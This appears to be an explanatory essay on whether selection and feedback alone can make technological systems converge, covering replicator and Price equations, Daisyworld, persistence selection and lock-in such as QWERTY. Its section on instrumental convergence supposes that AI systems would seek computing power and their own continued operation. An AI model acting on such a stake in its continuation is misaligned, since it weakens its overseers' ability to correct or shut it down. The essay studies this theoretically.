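# Selection Without a Designer: Can Feedback Alone Make Technological Systems Converge and Stay Converged?

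## What selection, feedback and convergence mean

Selection is a change in how common different variants are, caused by some lasting longer or leaving more copies than others. In living things, it accounts for much of the fit between organisms and their surroundings. But it does not require life, or anyone to intend the result. Molecules in a test tube, computer programs and industrial machines can all undergo selection if they differ in ways that affect how many of each kind there will be later.

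That generality raises the question of whether selection alone, with nobody steering, could push technological systems toward one outcome and keep them there. The question hardly arises for most products, such as kettles, because people decide to make them and the products themselves play no part. A machine that builds machines is different, because its features affect how many machines like it exist next year. If such machines also made and repaired all their own parts without human work, the mix of designs could come to depend on which designs multiplied and lasted, regardless of what their first owners had wanted.

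The nearest present cases are in software. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from the same trend. As AI systems do more of the work of designing AI systems, the traits of later systems will depend partly on which earlier ones left descendants. In Harris's model, humans still steer this selection by allocating the computing power.

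### Selection without a chooser

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes. Fitness here means the expected number of viable successors, or the factor by which a type multiplies per generation, and a fitter type need not be better in any other sense.

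Suppose some machines in a self-copying workshop have better bearings than others. Those machines break down less, so they finish more copies in a year, and the copies have the same bearings. The next year, a larger fraction of the machines has good bearings, even though nobody compared the bearings, preferred one kind or looked ahead.

Lewontin stressed that the conditions are general. They do not specify how traits are inherited, so inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. They do not require scarcity either. When two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs if one divides faster, because its share of the population rises even as both grow.

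An experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues, which Lewontin reviews, comes close to the bare minimum for selection. The researchers mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added an RNA template. Copying mistakes produced variants, some of which copied faster. With a chemical present that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, an hour of unrestricted growth would increase the ratio of mutant to original RNA about 42,000-fold. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes and the mutant had no advantage, because fitness depends on the environment as well as the type.

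The 1970 wording needs some correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not pass from parent to offspring, so long as some trait that affects it does. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. Counting offspring can also mislead. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that reproduce by splitting in two at different speeds. If one type takes a day and the other takes two, every individual leaves two offspring, but the first type doubles each day while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41. A machine design could likewise spread just because it takes less time to copy.

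Godfrey-Smith adds that parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations, so selection does not need perfect copying. It does not need random variation either, which matters for technology because people design most of the variants.

### The replicator equation

A replicator is anything whose copies resemble it and can serve as originals in turn. The replicator equation turns the conditions for selection into a rate of change. Let xᵢ be type i's share of the population, fᵢ its growth rate, and f̄ the average growth rate of the whole population, with each type counting in proportion to its share. Then

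dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type gains share when its growth rate is above the average and loses share when it is below. The rate of change is proportional to both the type's current share and the gap between its growth rate and the average. The xᵢ in front of the bracket reflects a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to strengthen or weaken its own cause, because copies make more copies. As the fast-growing types spread, they raise the average f̄, which shrinks their lead over it and limits their further gains.

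In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) derive the equation for a population large enough that random fluctuations average out. They also note that a type with a share of zero stays at zero. This kind of selection only changes the shares of existing types, so new types have to come from copying errors, designers or some other source.

A worked example gives a feel for the speed. Suppose that one machine design multiplies by 1.10 per cycle and its rival by 1.05, and that the faster design starts at 1 per cent of the population. The easiest thing to follow is the ratio between the two. It begins at 1 to 99, and each cycle multiplies it by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.0476. The faster design reaches half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

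n = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 4.595 / 0.0465 ≈ 99 cycles

The faster design takes another 99 cycles to go from half the population to 99 per cent, because the ratio must again change 99-fold. The whole process takes about 198 cycles. The design's share follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 9 per cent after 50 cycles and 91 per cent by cycle 148.

The slower design never shrinks in absolute numbers, and in the first 99 cycles it multiplies about 125-fold. Its share falls even without a shortage of materials, though a shortage could also make its numbers fall.

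The time to reach half depends a good deal on the faster design's starting share and growth factor. If the design starts at one in a million, it needs about 297 cycles. If it starts at 1 per cent but its growth factor is 1.06 instead of 1.10, it needs about 485. Lo and Zhao prove a more general result in a model with a changing environment, where adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the individuals with the best behaviour are rare enough at the start. These figures also leave out drift, or change by chance. If only one machine has a superior design, the design is lost if that machine breaks before copying itself.

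### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The replicator equation tracks how common each type is, but we are often more interested in an average, such as how much energy the machines use or how much human repair they need. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it in a few lines.

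Let qᵢ be type i's share now, wᵢ its fitness, w̄ the average fitness, and zᵢ the value of the trait in question. Among the successors, the fraction that descends from type i is qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. Write zᵢ′ for the average trait value of those descendants, which may differ from zᵢ. The population average then changes by

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Subtract and add the same quantity, Σqᵢ′zᵢ, and regroup:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

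The first sum keeps the trait values fixed while the shares move, which is selection. The second takes the new shares and lets the trait values move between parent and offspring. It covers copying errors, deliberate redesign, a change in the surroundings and anything else that is not selection. Substituting for qᵢ′ turns the first sum into a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and yields the usual form:

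w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where E stands for the average over the population.

The two parts can change the average in opposite directions. Suppose the two machine designs are equally common, and the faster one contains 4 kg of copper and the slower one 6 kg. One cycle of selection raises the faster design's share from 50 to about 51.2 per cent, which lowers the average copper content by 0.023 kg. But if each machine also contains 0.03 kg more copper than the machine it descends from, perhaps because its builders add shielding, the average rises by about 0.007 kg, even though the design with less copper has become more common.

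When every copy keeps its parent's type, the second term is zero. *The Price equation program* (2018) scores individuals in this case as 1 if they belong to a given type and 0 otherwise. The average score is the type's share, and its change depends only on the covariance between fitness and type.

Some critics, including Nowak and van Veelen, dismiss the Price equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations with known ancestry, but finds it useful for separating selection from other sources of change. He also grants that in its abstract form it does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection, which seriously limits its use in a debate about long-run convergence. Anyone who argues that machines must converge needs separate evidence for the fitness and inheritance values, because the equation holds for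 any values.

Now let the trait be fitness itself, and drop the second term. A covariance of fitness with itself is a variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

This is a discrete-time version of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. In the worked example, mean fitness rises fastest near the halfway point, by 0.0006 per cycle, and levels off as it nears 1.10.

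The theorem does not guarantee progress, because in this form it rests on two assumptions that technology could easily break. One is perfect inheritance. *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) derives Fisher's theorem and several of its relatives from the Price equation, and each derivation needs the second term to be close to zero, or at least small enough to ignore. Suppose that 5 per cent of the faster design's successors come out as the slower design. The number of fast machines then grows by a factor of only 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 per cycle, which is less than the slower design's 1.05. A population that begins with only fast machines ends up almost entirely slow, and mean fitness falls from 1.10 toward 1.05. Biologists call the critical error rate, here about 4.5 per cent, an error threshold. Harris shows that fitness also need not rise when AI systems design their own successors,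 unless further conditions hold.

Milder failures of inheritance slow selection down. Breeders calculate the response to selection by multiplying the advantage of the selected parents by the heritability of the trait, a number between 0 and 1. If the parents are 10 units above the average and heritability is 0.3, their offspring will be about 3 units above it.

The other assumption is that each type's fitness stays fixed. A hypothetical population contains builders, which make parts, and scavengers, which strip parts from other machines. Builders multiply by 1.10 per cycle when there are no scavengers and by 1.00 when scavengers are everywhere. The scavengers' factor is always 0.05 higher, so they take over, and their factor falls from 1.15 to 1.05 as they spread. Mean fitness falls from 1.10 to 1.05, even without copying errors.

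Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argues that Fisher never claimed that mean fitness must rise overall. Fisher's theorem covered only the part of the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes. He attributed the rest to changes in the environment, which included climate, crowding and other species. On this reading, selection always improves a population for the conditions of an instant earlier, but those conditions then change. Price concluded that mean fitness, measured by any fixed standard, is about as likely to fall as to rise. Grafen, in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, gives a formula for the total change, with added terms for the effects of stabilizing selection and mutation.

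### Selection that never settles

The scavengers bring the population to rest, but other systems never settle. When fitness depends on what the rest of the population does, there is a second feedback loop, in which each strategy's share of the population helps determine the payoffs and the payoffs change the shares. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, paper spreads when rock is common, scissors spread once paper is common, and rock returns once scissors are common.

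The long-run outcome depends on how much a win adds to a type's growth rate, b, and how much a loss subtracts, a, when a tie changes nothing. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a theorem that covers this case. If b is larger than a, the swings die away and each type settles at a third of the population. If the two are equal, the shares cycle forever around a closed loop whose size depends on where they started. If b is smaller than a, the swings widen. Each type in turn nearly fills the population and then collapses, and the losing shares get ever closer to zero without reaching it. In a finite population, a share that small would mean a handful of machines, and chance would eventually eliminate one type. One of the remaining two beats the other and would take over, so the winner would depend on which type died out first.

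Simulations with four types can show chaotic motion. Deliberate choice does not guarantee convergence either. Hofbauer and Sigmund analyse populations in which a few members at a time switch to whatever does best against the current mix. In rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, such a population ends in a permanent cycle too.

The evolutionarily stable state is the useful concept for populations that do settle. It is a mix of one or more types that selection restores after a small enough disturbance. A closely related idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, is a way of behaving that no small group of mutants can displace once everyone has adopted it. Hofbauer and Sigmund state two conditions for it. No mutant may do better against the residents than the residents do against each other. If a mutant does equally well against the residents, the residents must do better against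 the mutant than it does against its own kind. The strategy is guaranteed to resist only groups of mutants below a certain size, called the invasion barrier, and many games have no such strategy.

### Takeover, convergence across histories, and lasting

People use "convergence" to mean several things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. Takeover means one type's share of a single population approaches 100 per cent. Convergence across histories means separate starting points lead to the same outcome. An outcome is lasting if it returns after a disturbance and new variants cannot displace it.

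These properties need not occur together, even with two types. Suppose that machines use one of two connectors, A and B, and copy themselves faster when more of their neighbours can share parts with them. Let A machines multiply by 1.00 plus 0.10 times A's share of the population, and B machines by 1.00 plus 0.08 times B's share. The two types grow equally fast when A has about 44 per cent of the population. Above that share A takes over, and below it B does, although an all-A population would grow faster. Either result resists small disturbances. Once A has won, B machines would have to make up more than about 56 per cent of the population to reverse the outcome. Takeover is therefore stable, but which type wins depends on history.

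| How fitness works | Takeover? | Same end from separate starts? | Returns after a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design always grows faster | Yes | Yes, if both designs are present | Yes |
| Each design does better when common | Yes | No | Yes, up to a threshold |
| Each design does better when rare | No | Yes, the same mix | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes | No | No | No |

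The last column shows only whether a state is stable against the types in its model, because each of these models has a fixed list of types. To last, a state must also withstand new designs, which technology produces all the time, and a state that resists every existing design may still give way to a new one.

### Selection, design and instrumental convergence

A designer can reach the same result as selection by a different route. Designers act with a goal in mind and can reject a bad option before anyone builds it. Selection happens only once variants exist and some of them leave fewer successors than others.

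Lo and Zhao quantify the difference with a model in which a population must adapt to a changing environment. Under what they call Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection changes the mix of behaviours in the population. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. Generating more variants always helps, but the gain levels off on hard problems.

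If the agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, more search only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, but the correction may be slow. Design and selection can therefore operate in the same population at the same time and favour different behaviours.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two ways AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution: "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Both count as selection, and Godfrey-Smith regards the line between natural and artificial selection as having no theoretical importance within biology. The line does matter for steering, however, because a breeder can change the criteria.

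Instrumental convergence is the separate claim that agents with different goals will pursue similar means, because some means help with almost any goal. An AI system whose goal is to map the sea floor and another whose goal is to design medicines would both have reasons to secure electricity, computing power and their own continued operation. Their final goals need not become more alike. The argument depends on agency, meaning acting on a represented goal. It doesn't require copying, inheritance or a population, so it could apply to a single machine.

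Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that selection drives self-sufficient machinery toward the physical conditions its own parts need. Unlike instrumental convergence, it requires many machines and lasting differences among them, but no goals. Both arguments can predict machines that gather resources, so observing such machines would not show which argument explains them. Stopping all copying and replacement might, because agents with instrumental reasons would keep acquiring resources, whereas selection could no longer change the mix of machines.

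Any forecast about machines that build machines therefore depends on several facts. There must be heritable variation, meaning that the machines differ and pass their differences on to the machines they make. Selection must also change the mix of machines faster than design does, since engineers, or planning by the machines themselves, may change it on purpose before differences in copying have had time to. Showing that an outcome was inevitable requires separate starts that end in the same place, because we can't tell from a single history whether the winner was inevitable or lucky. Even an outcome that separate histories share will last only if it withstands disturbances and designs that nobody had tried before.

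## Selection by survival alone, without copying

Several biologists and philosophers argue that selection can occur without reproduction, because some things last longer than others. They call this persistence-based selection. Some peat bogs and national economies, for example, last much longer than others, and those are the ones we find later. Lewontin's three conditions seem to rule out this kind of selection because they mention parents and offspring, and bogs, economies and power grids do not reproduce. If persistence is enough for selection, technological systems could converge even where no machine ever copies itself.

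### Sorting without births

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the tougher quartz grains survive and wash down to the shore. The surviving grains are on average more resistant than those in the original rock, although no grain copied itself.

The same arithmetic works for feedback loops. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, of which 500 are fragile and fail at a rate of 10 per cent per period, and 500 are durable and fail at 1 per cent. After n periods, the expected numbers left are

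fragile: 500 × 0.90ⁿ

durable: 500 × 0.99ⁿ

After 50 periods, about 3 fragile loops and 303 durable ones remain, so the durable loops' share has risen from 50 to 99 per cent without any births. If each surviving loop counts as its own successor, fragile loops have a fitness of 0.90 and durable loops a fitness of 0.99. The ratio of durable to fragile loops therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 per period, as it would if the loops were copying themselves at different speeds.

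A second set of 1,000 loops would end up with nearly the same mix, so this is convergence across histories as well as takeover. But it does not last, because only about 3 durable loops remain after 500 periods, and the chance that any survive to period 1,000 is about 2 per cent. Bourrat simulated 5,000 "survivors", each with its own fixed chance of getting through a time step, and that population also died out quickly because there were no births.

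### Loops that keep themselves going

The more interesting candidates for selection by survival alone are systems that, unlike quartz grains, do something that helps them persist. In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues argue that persistence-based selection acts mainly on feedback cycles that involve living things. Whether a cycle amplifies or dampens a disturbance helps determine how long it lasts. No single part has this property, because it depends on how the parts affect one another.

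In peat bogs, one of their examples, Sphagnum mosses make the soil acidic and waterlogged, which stops trees from establishing and so preserves the bog. In grasslands, grass promotes fire, which kills woody plants and leaves ground that suits more grass. Grasslands have spread over a third of the Earth's productive land in roughly the last 35 million years. Transplant experiments in African savannahs found that fire, rather than climate, limits where trees can grow.

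Other cycles keep themselves going by reusing materials. The Amazon rainforest can grow on very poor soil because it recycles its nutrients and even its rainfall. Lenton and colleagues point out that such cycles can form from by-products, with one organism's waste becoming another's food. No organism has to sacrifice anything for the whole, so selection among the organisms need not break the cycle.

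The parts of these cycles die and get replaced, but the cycles persist. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle, once a prominent critic of the Gaia hypothesis (the idea that life regulates conditions on Earth for its own benefit), describes this with the slogan "it's the song, not the singer", where the song is the cycle and the singers are the organisms that carry it out. For example, many kinds of microbe can carry out a given step of the nitrogen cycle. If one kind disappears, its food accumulates and another kind that can use the same food multiplies, so the cycle continues. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle counts differences in persistence, as well as differences in reproduction, as a legitimate basis for natural selection.

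If persistence-based selection shapes whole systems, similar systems should appear in separate places even when their parts differ. Lenton and colleagues point to savannahs in South America, Africa, India and Australia, which have a similar structure but different species. They leave open whether persistence-based selection caused this similarity.

### Daisyworld

A feedback loop can also hold conditions steady without any part of it aiming to. The standard demonstration is Daisyworld, a model that Watson and Lovelock (1983) called a parable in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*. In the model, a slowly brightening star shines on an imaginary planet with bare grey ground and black and white daisies. Both kinds of daisy grow best at the same moderate temperature and fail when it is much colder or hotter. Black daisies absorb more light than the ground and are warmer than their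 surroundings, while white daisies reflect more and are cooler.

The daisies also change the temperature of the planet. Suppose that white daisies reflect 75 per cent of the light, bare ground 50 per cent and black daisies 25 per cent. If white daisies cover a fraction w of the planet and black daisies a fraction b, the planet as a whole reflects

A = 0.75w + 0.25b + 0.50(1 − w − b)

and absorbs heat in proportion to the star's brightness times (1 − A).

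While the star is dim, only black daisies are warm enough to grow. As they spread, they darken and warm the planet, which helps them spread further. Once the planet is warm enough, white daisies can grow too. If the star then brightens a little more, the black daisies overheat first and the white ones take over some of their ground. The planet reflects more light, and its temperature falls back toward where it was. If the star dims, the same steps happen in reverse.

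With these numbers, covering 40 per cent of a bare planet with white daisies cuts the heat it absorbs by 20 per cent, and covering the same area with black daisies raises it by 20 per cent. A full shift from black to white could therefore offset a 50 per cent rise in the star's output. This regulation fails when the star becomes so bright that even white daisies start to die. Their deaths expose darker ground, which heats the planet further and kills more of them, so the feedback that had steadied the temperature now raises it.

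The exercise was meant to show that the daisies do not need to plan any of this. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), early critics had objected that regulation on a planetary scale would need foresight by organisms.

But the model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Both colours are available from the start, and daisies that warm or cool themselves also warm or cool the planet. If white daisies cooled themselves but gave off a gas that warmed the planet, their spread in hot conditions would make the heat worse. Doolittle has therefore said that the regulation is "baked in". Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, reply that the original model only had to show that regulation was possible, and that later models assume less. In one of these, by Williams and Lenton, the rules cover only how microbes reproduce and mutate, and nutrient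 recycling emerges from those rules.

Daisyworld is better evidence that regulation can arise without intent than that selection can work through persistence alone. The model has only one planet, and its daisies reproduce and compete in the ordinary way. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, note that such models include no selection between planets, so the regulation is a side effect of selection among the daisies.

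### A closed ecosystem that organises itself

A more recent model has many separate starts, so it can test for convergence across histories. Goyal, Flamholz and colleagues, in *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles*, simulated communities of microbes in a sealed world where light comes in but no material enters or leaves. The microbes live by moving electrons between chemicals, and each species can carry out only some of the possible reactions. A species grows if each of its members obtains more energy than it needs to maintain itself, and shrinks if they obtain less:

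growth rate = energy obtained per individual − maintenance energy

Every reaction uses up one form of a chemical and produces another. As the product builds up, the reaction yields less energy, while the reverse reaction yields more. A species that becomes too common therefore gets less energy from its own reaction and helps species that turn its waste back into something useful. This feedback can balance the cycles without central control.

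The researchers ran 1,000 such ecosystems under the same physical conditions, with three chemical cycles and random sets of species from a pool of 100. Once an ecosystem had enough species, it almost always settled into stable recycling, and it recovered when the researchers disturbed the species' populations. The ecosystems ended up with different species, but material flowed through their cycles at similar rates. Starting with more species made the surviving communities more varied but barely increased the variation in flow rates.

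The ecosystems were also fairly efficient, although no species did anything except grow when it could. On average, they captured about 100 times as much energy as communities with random numbers of each species, but only about a tenth as much as communities in which a computer had chosen the numbers to maximise the total energy captured.

The convergence was strongest when the light gave barely enough energy to sustain an ecosystem. With a stronger energy source, there were more ways to survive, and both the species and the flow rates varied more. Nobody has shown that the same holds for technology, but if it does, systems with barely enough energy would resemble one another more than systems with energy to spare.

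As in Daisyworld, though, the members of each ecosystem reproduce. The ecosystems do not compete, and in the model they can become alike without any of them dying out. They converge because their members grow under the same physical constraints. This supports the claim that separate feedback loops can reach the same outcome without a designer, but it does not show that survival alone made them converge.

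### Why sorting runs out of improvements

Sorting can only keep or remove what already exists. In the example with 1,000 loops, the average failure rate falls from 5.5 per cent per period to about 1.1 per cent, but no loop becomes more reliable, and the average cannot fall below 1 per cent. In earlier work that Bourrat discusses, Okasha argued on these grounds that selection among things that do not reproduce is uninteresting because it cannot produce adaptations.

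New variants would help, but much less than they would with copying. Suppose an improvement needs two changes, and each loop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of undergoing each in its lifetime. Among 1,000 loops, about one will undergo the first change, and the chance that that loop also undergoes the second is only 1 in 1,000. If the loops could copy themselves, the first change could spread to all 1,000, and then about one would undergo the second. Copying makes the two-step improvement roughly a thousand times more likely, and the advantage grows with every further step. Bourrat accepts that complex adaptations are nearly impossible without reproduction, though not impossible in principle.

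Bourrat argues that reproduction can itself evolve from a population of survivors, using simulations that add one feature at a time. If a single survivor gains the ability to produce offspring but cannot pass that ability on, the population lasts longer but still dies out. If up to a fifth of the offspring inherit the ability, the population recovers to its full size, but the most durable individuals level off at about 5 per cent of it because offspring do not inherit durability. When offspring also inherit durability, the most durable type takes over within 150 time steps.

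In another simulation, Bourrat let mutations change the share of offspring that could reproduce and how reliably parents passed that share on. Both rose almost to their maximum, and after about 104,000 steps more than 99.5 per cent of the population could reproduce. Inheritance was very poor at first, but selection improved it because lineages that passed on the ability more reliably left more descendants.

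These simulations make it plausible that copying is a product of selection as well as a condition for it. They do not explain how copying first arises, because Bourrat manually adds the first mutant that can produce offspring. A set of pipelines or power stations that merely outlasts competing sets has no obvious equivalent of that mutation.

### Growth, recruitment and time

Defenders of persistence-based selection also reply that a loop that lasts can grow and take in new parts without reproducing, and that it has more time to change.

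A loop that lasts longer has more time to become more robust. Suppose every loop has a 1 per cent chance per period of a change that makes it more robust. A durable loop, which fails at 1 per cent per period, has about a 50 per cent chance of improving before it fails. A fragile loop, which fails at 10 per cent per period, has about a 9 per cent chance. Improvements therefore tend to accumulate in loops that were already durable. Harmful changes can accumulate there too, so the argument holds only if helpful changes are common enough or the loop can get rid of harmful ones.

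Growth adds to the advantage. Lenton and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a larger system has room for more specialised parts, specialisation improves its performance, and better performance makes it larger still. New parts join through what Doolittle calls recruitment. For example, a nutrient cycle supports any microbe that can perform one of its steps. Because the microbes mutate and reproduce, the nutrient cycle gains innovations that it could not have produced by survival alone.

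This answers much of the objection, but it does so by bringing copying back in at a lower level. Lenton and colleagues are cautious about how much the higher level adds. In their comparison of mechanisms, they say that neither sorting by physical stability nor the spread of systems across space produces new system-level adaptations. For cycles that recruit their members, they enter "Yes?" (the question mark is theirs).

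Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, built a model to find out when the higher level makes a difference. Two recycling routes for the same nutrient share one step, so it is hard to separate them, and the researchers tell them apart by an effect on the climate. By-products of the first route build up until they cross a threshold, and the altered climate then suppresses a species that the second route needs. In one pair of runs, the first route displaced the second when the climate process was 10 times slower than the biology, but not when it was 20 times slower.

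The average level of the nutrient fell after the losing route disappeared, so the winning route was not better for the system as a whole. Boyle and colleagues estimate a roughly 1 in 20 chance of all the necessary steps occurring together. They expect this kind of selection to matter in rare upheavals, such as the rise of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, but not in how complex adaptations gradually build up.

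Hermida and Okasha accept that selection can act on survival alone, provided there is a population of varying things. They argue that such selection can explain why a trait remains or becomes more common, but that something at a lower level must explain where the trait came from. They reject extending the idea to a single system, such as the Earth's biosphere. If a system acquires a helpful feature and then survives, it may have survived because of the feature or by luck. We cannot tell which from one case, just as we cannot tell from one toss whether a coin is biased. The same problem would arise for a single worldwide network of self-sufficient machinery.

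Lenton and colleagues describe a mechanism for single systems called sequential selection. An unstable system breaks down and reorganises, perhaps several times, until it reaches a stable arrangement. In the northern Pueblo region of the American Southwest, at least four attempts at a stable political order ended in violence and dispersal. A relatively stable order emerged around AD 1300 and lasted until the Spanish invaded two centuries later. Much of the population and its culture survived each collapse, so people did not have to start from nothing. Hermida and Okasha find the idea sensible but doubt that it is selection, because the new arrangement never competes with others that exist at the same time. There is also no guarantee that the new arrangement will be better than the last one.

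### Farming, industry and infrastructure

Lenton and colleagues extend their argument to some technologies. Farming arose independently in six to ten regions and spread across the world. Irrigation, terraces and fertiliser let the same land feed more people, and a larger population can build and maintain more of them. In the industrial revolution, new technologies, capitalism and a growing labour force reinforced one another. Banks still finance extractive industries and governments still subsidise them, and in return the industries provide capital and keep voters content.

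These feedback loops are plausible, but survival alone does not explain their spread. People copy successful farms and factories, and they combine inventions from different places. Lenton and colleagues concede that persistence-based selection is too slow to explain rapid recent cultural change, plausibly because it cannot combine improvements that arise in separate systems.

They do not analyse supply chains or technical standards. Both may contain the right kind of feedback loop, since suppliers settle near their customers and a standard with many users attracts more. But a standard can also win through increasing returns to an early lead, without a population of rivals in which the fragile ones fail first. To attribute the outcome to persistence-based selection, one would need many comparable supply chains or standards, and evidence that some feature of the survivors kept them going.

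Even a loop that dominates the world may not last. Lenton and colleagues argue that an industrial system running on fossil fuels cannot persist, because the fuel is finite and the damage from burning it accumulates. They ask whether such a system must fail before another can replace it, or whether people can replace it sooner.

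## How feedback can lock in an accident of history

A technical standard can take over because each new user makes it more useful to the next, an effect economists call increasing returns. In the 1980s, the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David argued that under increasing returns, small chance events can decide which technology wins, and that the winner becomes very hard to displace. If they are right, feedback can lock in a winner every time history is rerun, but the winner may differ from one run to the next.

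### Pólya urns

The Pólya urn is a simple model of feedback combined with chance. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this. Each draw copies a ball and neither colour has an advantage, so any change in their shares is drift.

Suppose r of the N balls are red. The expected red share after the next draw is

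(r/N) × (r + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − r/N) × r/(N + 1) = r/N

which is the same as the current share. On average, then, the share neither rises nor falls. Its movements also shrink as the urn fills, and after 1,000 draws one more ball changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A standard theorem about processes of this kind, called bounded martingales, guarantees that the share settles at some value.

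That value could be anything. The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red, blue, red has the same chance, and so does blue, red, red, so the chance of two reds in three draws is 3/12, or 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. In general, the chance of k reds in n draws is

[n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × [k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!] = 1/(n + 1)

which does not depend on k. As the draws continue, the final share becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. One urn may settle at 12 per cent red and another at 71 per cent, although both began the same way and followed the same rule.

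Chance has this much influence only because the urn starts nearly empty. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, the red share ends within about 7 percentage points of 50 per cent in 95 per cent of runs.

In this urn, a colour's chance of being copied equals its share. The outcome changes if popularity counts for more than that. Let b be the number of blue balls, and suppose that

chance of red = r²/(r² + b²)

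With 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, the chance of red is now 69 per cent, so red tends to gain. The share of either red or blue eventually approaches 100 per cent. The first colour drawn takes over in about 88 per cent of histories, and in about 54 per cent the other colour never comes up.

If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share of each colour approaches one half in every history. Feedback can therefore lead separate histories to the same share or to different ones, depending on how the chance of adoption responds to the current share.

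### Increasing returns in a market

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, found the same pattern among rational, fully informed buyers. Technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order as their old equipment wears out, and each makes one permanent choice.

Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B, and each buyer is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type values A at 10 and B at 8, the second values A at 8 and B at 10, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first, all buyers follow their own preference, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once A is 21 buyers ahead, that lead is worth 2.1, which outweighs the second type's preference of 2 for B. Everyone then buys A, and its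 lead can only grow. If B gets 21 ahead first, everyone buys B. On average, the market locks in after 441 purchases.

Buyers' preferences change the odds of each technology winning but don't determine which one does. If the first type of buyer valued A at 12 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 41 to win those buyers over, and A would win in about 66 per cent of histories instead of 50.

A small subsidy soon can no longer reverse the outcome. In the original example, 1,000 purchases after A locks in, a buyer who naturally prefers B would still get about 100 more from A. A subsidy for B would have to exceed that amount, which is fifty times the buyer's original preference.

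The winner can also be the worse technology in the long run, even without chance. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 per adopter, and B is worth 9 plus 0.3 per adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. After 100 purchases A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 39 if everyone had chosen it. A always wins in this example, so lock-in to a poor technology does not by itself show that the outcome was an accident.

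Lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing as more people adopt a technology. When each adopter instead makes a technology less attractive, for instance by using up the best sites for dams, later adopters turn to whichever technology is behind. In Arthur's model, the two then end with equal shares regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. Both technologies may also survive if the benefits of popularity level off.

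Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars because of an early lead. Petrol gained that lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the available steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and their production increased its lead. Some later engineering studies suggested that a well-developed steam car could have competed, but steam cars never got the same development, so we can't know whether one would have won.

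### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to the typewriter that Christopher Sholes developed between 1867 and 1873. The bars that struck the paper tended to jam, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington then bought the manufacturing rights and made the final changes. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and better engineering was about to remove the original reason for the layout. A rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by 1905 the main manufacturers of rival machines also offered QWERTY.

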